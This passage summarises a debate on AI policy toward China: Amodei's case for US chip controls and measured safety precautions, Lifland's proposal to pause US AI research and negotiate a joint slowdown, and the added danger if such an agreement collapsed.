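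According to the summary in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei answers briefly that the United States has other ways to hold China back, has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and must weigh the race against the need for safety. Amodei supports three bills on chips to help hold China back. Mowshowitz agrees with this answer, though he thinks much less of Anthropic's safety standards than Amodei does.

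Lifland agrees that the United States has room to slow down but thinks it can't slow down enough alone. He expects safety work to take many years, so he would have American companies pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that they are serious, and then try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused and raced ahead, they would resume research as slowly as they could without losing.

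An agreement with China could delay AI progress by years or even decades. But unused chips and methods would accumulate for far longer than under a purely American limit, so the agreement's collapse would be much more dangerous.
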